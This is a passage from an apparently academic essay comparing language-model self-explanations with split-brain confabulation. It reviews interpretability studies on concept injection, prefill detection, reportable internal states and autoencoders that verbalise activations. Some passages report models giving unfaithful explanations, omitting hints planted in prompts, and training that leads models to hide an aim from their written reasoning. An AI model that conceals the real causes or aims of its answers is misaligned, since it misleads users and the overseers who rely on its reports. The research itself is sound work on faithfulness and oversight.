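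Sarkar is right that the explanation comes from further runs of the same network. But when a model explains its own answer in the same conversation, attention gives those runs access to many of the states that produced the answer. His argument therefore works for the weights and the training data but goes too far for the states. Only experiments can show whether the model uses the states it can access. His conclusion fits better when a different model does the explaining or someone has deleted the cause, because the relevant states are unavailable then.

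### Justifying an answer and saying what caused it

Choi thinks critics like Sarkar ask for the wrong kind of explanation. When we ask someone "Why did you say that?", we usually want reasons that make sense of the statement. People don't answer by describing their neurons, and Choi sees no more reason to expect a model to list its internal states. He thinks a model's justification can be correct if it fits the facts about the subject matter.

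This is close to the conversational account of P.S.'s reply, in which he was saying how the pictures went together. It is a fair answer to anyone who wants a complete mechanical description. But a person can state many causes without mentioning neurons, such as "I picked the shovel because I saw snow" or "I answered B because the professor thought so." The unfaithful explanations are wrong about causes of this kind.

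A model can justify B well in all four arrangements: when it chose B itself, when someone else typed B, when the real cause is gone, and when another model chose B. If B is correct, the same chemistry supports it in every case, so a good justification gives almost no information about what produced the answer.

Barez and colleagues give three reasons to hold models to a stricter standard than people, who also often give false reasons. First, in important matters, people can check someone's account against documents and other evidence, whereas users often rely on a model's reasoning without checking it. Second, training can lead a model to leave an aim out of its written reasoning, and people don't normally go through similar training. Third, researchers may inspect a model's internal states in ways that it would be wrong to inspect a person's thoughts. These are good reasons to demand faithful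 explanations from models, but they don't affect how closely a model's failures resemble P.S.'s.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compares model explanations with confabulation more generally, citing patients with brain lesions and Nisbett and Wilson's work. In one example, a model recommended a change to a computer program and predicted that the program would run faster because it would fetch data more efficiently. The program did run slightly faster, but apparently not for that reason.

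The model may have correctly reported why it recommended the change, even though it was wrong about the program. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes an effective drug because of a mistaken theory can accurately report that she acted on that theory. The example therefore falls outside the four arrangements, which all concern why the model gave its answer.

### The patients as pattern completers

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) use language models to understand people, rather than the reverse. In their theory, a person decides what to do much as a language model continues a text, by predicting what comes next from what is currently in mind. Someone might in effect ask what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what such a person would do here, and then act on the last answer.

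Split-brain patients have been cited as evidence for pattern completion because their made-up reasons fit whatever information reached the left hemisphere. Pattern completion does predict P.S.'s reply about the shovel, but so do Carruthers's account and ordinary guessing. P.S. also gave the reply after he had chosen, so it is better evidence of how he explained the choice than of how he made it.

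Pattern completion doesn't require a separate interpreter, so if Leibo and colleagues are right, Gazzaniga's premise 5 loses support. It also doesn't imply that explanations must be false. When the professor's remark is still in the conversation, mentioning it is one natural way to continue the text. If someone deletes the remark, the model has only the question and the letter to continue from, and a plausible chemical explanation becomes much more likely. The theory therefore predicts that explanations will depend heavily on what remains in the conversation, but it doesn't predict how often a model will mention a cause that is still there.

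### Looking for a part that only explains

None of these comparisons identifies a dedicated system. The same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, but a model could still have such a system, just as a single brain contains specialised regions. Some components of a network might contribute mainly when the model is explaining something.

Researchers can look for such components more easily in a model than in a person, because they can switch off parts of the network and ask the same questions again. The best evidence would be a double dissociation, as in patients. Switching off some components should leave the model able to describe and predict events but not explain them, and switching off others should leave it able to explain events but not describe or predict them.

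A negative result would be less informative, because a model might keep explaining after it had lost the components that normally produce its explanations. Barez and colleagues describe the "Hydra effect", in which one route through a network takes over when researchers block another. A young brain can reorganise in a similar way after an injury.

Researchers should also vary what the model has to explain. If switching off some components removed every kind of explanation and little else, those components would be a good candidate for Gazzaniga's interpreter. If the model could still explain why a glass broke, but not why a neighbour slammed a door or why it gave its own answers, the result would fit Carruthers's mindreading faculty better. If it lost only the ability to explain its own answers, the components would be doing something that neither Gazzaniga nor Carruthers proposed, perhaps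 reading the states that produced those answers.

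## What experiments show about models explaining themselves

Researchers can switch off parts of a model to look for a separate explaining system. They can also change an internal state that helps produce an answer. If the model's explanation of that answer then changes too, the explanation depends on that state.

In most experiments so far, the model only has to report an internal state, such as which word it is representing or whether it meant to write its last answer, rather than explain its behavior. These reports are easier to check than explanations, and a model that could never give them would have little chance of explaining itself faithfully. But a model that correctly reports a state may still be wrong about how that state affected its output.

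### Adding 36 and 59

The study behind the Dallas example, published in March 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the network partly used features that worked like a lookup table, where a feature is a pattern in the internal states that researchers can link to a meaning. One of these features stood for adding something near 36 to something near 60. Other features did some calculating. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, writing down 5 and carrying the one, and didn't mention the lookup table.

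Barez and colleagues class this explanation as incomplete rather than false, which seems too lenient if nothing in the network carried a one. Either way, the model's explanation matches what any onlooker would have said, because nearly everyone who writes about adding two-digit numbers describes carrying. To find out whether the explanation depended at all on the features that did the adding, researchers would have to change those features and ask the model again.

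They did make a change of this kind in the Dallas example, though to test the answer rather than an explanation. When they replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the trace comes from a second network that engineers train to imitate the original model. That network could reach the same answers by another route, so it matters that the swap changed the original model's answer.

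Models also leave out causes of their answers that are written in the prompt. In a 2025 study, researchers planted an answer in the prompt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note a warning that such tests can exaggerate the problem.

### Planting a word in the network

Tracing a computation takes a great deal of work, and researchers may misread what they find. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by planting the content himself. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's internal state just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average state for other words. He then added this pattern, *v*, to the states at one layer while the model worked on a different prompt:

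*h*′(*i*, *l*) = *h*(*i*, *l*) + α*v*.

The number α sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The concepts were 50 randomly chosen words. The released Claude models reported no injection in 100 trials without one.

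A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it wrote the word. Otherwise the model could have learned about the injection by reading its own text, which would be much like cross-cueing in a split-brain patient. This happened on some trials. In one, the model denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", then remarked that this was odd and changed its answer.

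An injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose usual answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

The successful reports therefore depended on the planted state through a route inside the network. But Opus 4.1 failed on about four in five trials, even though the prompt had told it what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept. The model also tended to add details, such as a thought feeling "overly intense". Lindsey could not check these details and warns that they may be confabulated.

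The experiment resembles the shovel trial less than it may seem to, because the planted pattern did not produce an answer that the model then had to explain.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer, because it concerns something the model appears to have said. He showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. On the next turn he asked whether it had meant to say that, and models usually answered that it was an accident.

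Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, but injected the pattern for the prefilled word into the model's internal states at the sentence, before the answer. Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. Injecting an unrelated word, or the right word after the answer, did not have the same effect. Whether the model disowned a word therefore depended partly on what it had been representing before the word appeared.

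When the model accepted the word as its own, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one of Lindsey's two examples it gave the reason confidently, and in the other it seemed to find its own reason bizarre and backed away from it. This resembles the switched-photograph experiments, except that the participants still had a memory of the face they had chosen, which contradicted the photograph, whereas Lindsey had altered the model's record to agree with the prefilled word. Given that record, the model could fairly say it had meant the word, but the record didn't support the reason it added. Lindsey counted how often the model disowned a word, not how often it invented a reason.

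Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested the same ability in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They used eight pairs of prompts, each with an open-ended prompt and a specific one, such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". The model answered the open-ended prompt freely and was then asked whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. Just before it replied, the researchers replaced its stored states for that prompt with those from the specific one, leaving the answer unchanged. The model then reported a prefill that had never happened. This error occurred in all eight pairs for at least one timing of the swap.

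The reverse also worked. In five of the pairs, the model reliably detected a short prefill such as "Haggis is", giving a probability of between 56% and 99% that there had been one. After the researchers swapped in states that matched the prefilled topic, that probability fell below 1% in four pairs and to 16% in the fifth.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's report about its own answer can depend on the states behind that answer. The swap didn't change the text, so someone reading it would have had no reason to change their mind. But the prompts were very simple, and the model only had to give a verdict, not a reason.

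Asvin G. and Lindsey also found a partial separation. A model continues its own text with more certainty than text that another model wrote, which suggests that it recognises its own writing even without being asked. They traced part of this effect to a representation of how surprising the latest token was. They then split the effect of their swap into a part along the directions representing surprise and uncertainty, and the remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect. So the model recognises its text by one mechanism while writing and by another when reporting on it, and the second seems to run only when a report is needed. That makes the second mechanism a little like an interpreter, but it compares an intention with a piece of text rather than looking for causes in general.

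### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

Lindsey's planted-word result has held up in open models, but the replications also show that a model may report a disturbance without correctly identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Leaving out incoherent answers, Qwen reported an injection on up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept on at most 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

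When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, rather than words related to the planted concept. If the models had been partly reading that concept, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people detect a real signal that something is unusual, then invent an account of what it is. V.P. was in a similar position when she felt scared without knowing about the film, except that she said she was guessing.

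Their control questions are a reason for caution. In one condition where Qwen did well, it also claimed on 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so some of the effect remains. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection in a different model, which it could not detect, as in itself.

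Smaller models may show no sign of detecting injections once their general bias towards answering yes is removed. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the injection question with questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found that the yes/no test mostly measured this bias. By contrast, *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes open models whose middle layers registered an injection that the models then denied in writing. A split-brain patient who could point to a spoon but said he had seen nothing showed the same pattern, although no one had cut a connection in the models.

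#### Is this introspection or an alarm?

A model may be able to detect a change to its internal states accurately without representing those states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests that models may just be sensitive to irregularities, which they then report. In support of this, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a change to the text they are reading. It also criticises the usual controls, in which researchers often compare a planted concept with a random pattern of the same size. Two such patterns can damage the computation by very different amounts, and the model may be detecting the damage.

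*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change is a kind of introspection, provided that the report depends on the change through an internal route and isn't just the planted word appearing in the output. That is a reasonable use of the term, but such detection is little evidence that a model can explain its answers. A model that detected only that something odd had happened while it was answering would still have to guess why it had answered B.

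#### Separate circuits for detecting and naming

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that detect injected concepts. They injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers, and found that certain features, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "no" by default. An injected concept activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates and let the model answer "yes".

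When the researchers switched off the gates' response to the injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. To measure naming separately, they started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought and let it supply the topic. Naming fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Lederman and Mahowald found roughly the opposite in Qwen. When they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, it named the concept far less often, but detection changed much less. Together, the two results come close to a double dissociation, although the models and interventions were different.

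Detecting a disturbance and naming its content are thus largely separate abilities, and neither amounts to explaining. The gates don't seem to be dedicated to self-reports, since many are also active around negative answers to other questions. The unmodified detection circuit appears only after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one.

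### Reporting preferences that researchers chose at random

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) gave models preferences that nobody could guess, so that the models could not rely on common sense to explain their choices. According to Lindsey's summary, the study trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions after randomly setting how much weight to give each attribute of the options. In choosing a flat, for example, ceiling height might count three times as much as rent. The models could then report these preferences accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved their reports.

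This gets closer to reasons than the planted words do, because the amounts drive the decisions. An onlooker relying on general knowledge would not guess that someone cared so much about ceilings, and the models had no record of their behaviour to interpret. Carruthers could still answer that a model might work out its preferences from imagined choices, as a person might picture two flats and notice which one appeals. The result doesn't exclude this kind of self-interpretation from internal evidence.

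The result also doesn't show that ordinary models can do this. Lederman and Mahowald list Li and colleagues (2025) among several groups that have trained models to report internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* objects to such training in general because it may create a mechanism for one task instead of revealing an ability the model already had.

#### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

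Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models predicted it better than other models trained on the same behaviour, including a stronger one. The researchers concluded that a model has privileged access to itself.

Song and colleagues offered a more ordinary explanation, that models predict other models better the more alike they are. A model is most similar to itself, so it should predict itself best. After accounting for similarity, they found no further advantage in self-prediction. If someone could predict her identical twin's choices almost as well as her own, her success with her own would be weak evidence of introspection.

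Lindsey thinks both groups have a point. In his view, a model does predict itself better, because the predictor and the model being predicted share all their learned concepts, but this doesn't show that the model is aware of how it is processing a question. The dispute is also about predictions, and a person can predict that she will order the soup without knowing why she always orders it. For reports about altered internal states, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* finds that almost no studies use an independent observer. The usual "observer" either reads the same input as the model or is the same altered model answering about someone else.

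### A band of reportable states

If part of a model specialises in explaining, researchers might find it by looking for the states the model can talk about. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for these states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they measured how much an internal pattern would affect the words the model might later write, averaged over many contexts. They called the resulting set of patterns the J-space, which lies mainly in the middle layers and accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any one of them.

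In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space with the global workspace, a system that in their theory makes selected information available to the whole brain. They may favour the comparison because they developed the theory, but they also describe where it fails. In one of their examples, the model had to work out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation, while writing an unrelated sentence, and the J-space contained 9 and then 7.

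Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the J-space pattern for Spanish with the one for French while the model read a passage in Spanish. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in. When asked what currency the language's country of origin used before the euro, it gave the franc instead of the peseta. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

This is the closest thing yet to a disconnection inside a model. The process that continued the text still had the correct information about its language, while the model's answers about the language relied on false information that the experimenters had planted. The result also clearly shows that such reports depend on particular internal states. A useful next step would be to ask the altered model why it continued in Spanish. If it invented a reason for a French text to contain Spanish, it would be doing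 much the same thing P.S. did when he explained the shovel.

#### What goes when the reportable states go

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the strongest J-space patterns. Most of the model's basic abilities survived, but it became much worse at tasks that need flexible reasoning. This result doesn't fit Gazzaniga's hypothesis, because general reasoning suffered too. The J-space looks more like the general abilities that Gazzaniga's critics appeal to, which people use for explaining and for much else.

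The removal was so broad that it could have taken out a smaller explaining system along with its surroundings. To find such a system, researchers would need to remove J-space patterns selectively, but there may be no clear boundary between what to remove and what to leave. Dehaene and Naccache note that the J-space has no units of its own, because its patterns are directions in the same units that carry everything else.

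The J-space may still help explain false explanations. It leaves out information that the model uses only for routine work, such as the running count of characters in a line, unless the task requires it. Gurnee and colleagues first estimated that it could hold about 25 concepts at once, but later analyses suggested that many of these overlap and that it holds perhaps six distinct ideas. Most of what produces an answer must therefore stay outside it.

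If the lookup table never enters the J-space, a model asked how it added 36 and 59 can only fall back on what it knows about sums, which would explain why it describes carrying. Dehaene and Naccache suggest this kind of gap between what a model computes and what it can report, and compare it with Gazzaniga's patients, but they say the evidence is still thin. Since a task can bring character counts into the J-space, researchers could try to bring in the lookup features too and see whether the model stops describing carrying.

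### A second network that describes the first

Engineers can also attach a separate explaining system to a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, built one called the natural language autoencoder. As Šekrst and Geld describe it, one copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a single internal state from the original model where it would normally receive a word, and writes a few short phrases about it. A shortened second copy, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the state from these phrases alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the estimate, *ĥ*, is close to the actual state, *h*.

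The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average state. A system that ignored the phrases and always returned the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. For three Claude models the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8. The phrases therefore carry much of the information in a state, though each autoencoder reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way up.

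The phrases may not explain anything. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description in two parts. The first lists the apologetic words that a state responds to, and the second describes the state as a decision to break bad news gently. If the reconstructor can find the right state from the first part alone, the second could be false or missing without lowering the score. They conclude that the training rewards a description for identifying a state, even if it is wrong about what the state does.

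Some of the descriptions do clearly connect with what the model does next. In one test, the verbalizer's description of the model's state at the end of a line of verse included a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the state from both versions and used the difference between the two states to alter the original model. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this result, but they point out that the change in the model's behaviour, not the reconstruction score, confirmed the description.

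Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report similar evidence. When they deleted single claims about the input text from the descriptions, reconstruction worsened more if the claim was true than if it was false. Among false claims, deleting one on a related subject did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, so a false claim that is close to the truth evidently helps reconstruction. Both trends were noisy, and the rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

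None of this means that the descriptions are usually wrong. In one case, a model repeated its earlier answer instead of using the output of a tool that researchers had rigged. The verbalizer's phrases attributed this to a stored answer, and a separate trace of the computation supported that explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves advise treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest where people most want the tool, for instance when they suspect that a model has a hidden aim.

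A verbalizer receives the internal state it describes, which P.S.'s left hemisphere did not. In the same situation, though, it could still mention the snow and be wrong about whether the snow led to the choice of the shovel.

The autoencoder is certainly separable, since engineers can remove it and the original model will answer questions and explain its answers exactly as before. For the same reason, it is no evidence that the original model contains an interpreter. It shows that one network can put another network's states into words, which is roughly what Gazzaniga proposed for the left hemisphere, but here people designed the division of labour and trained each part for it.
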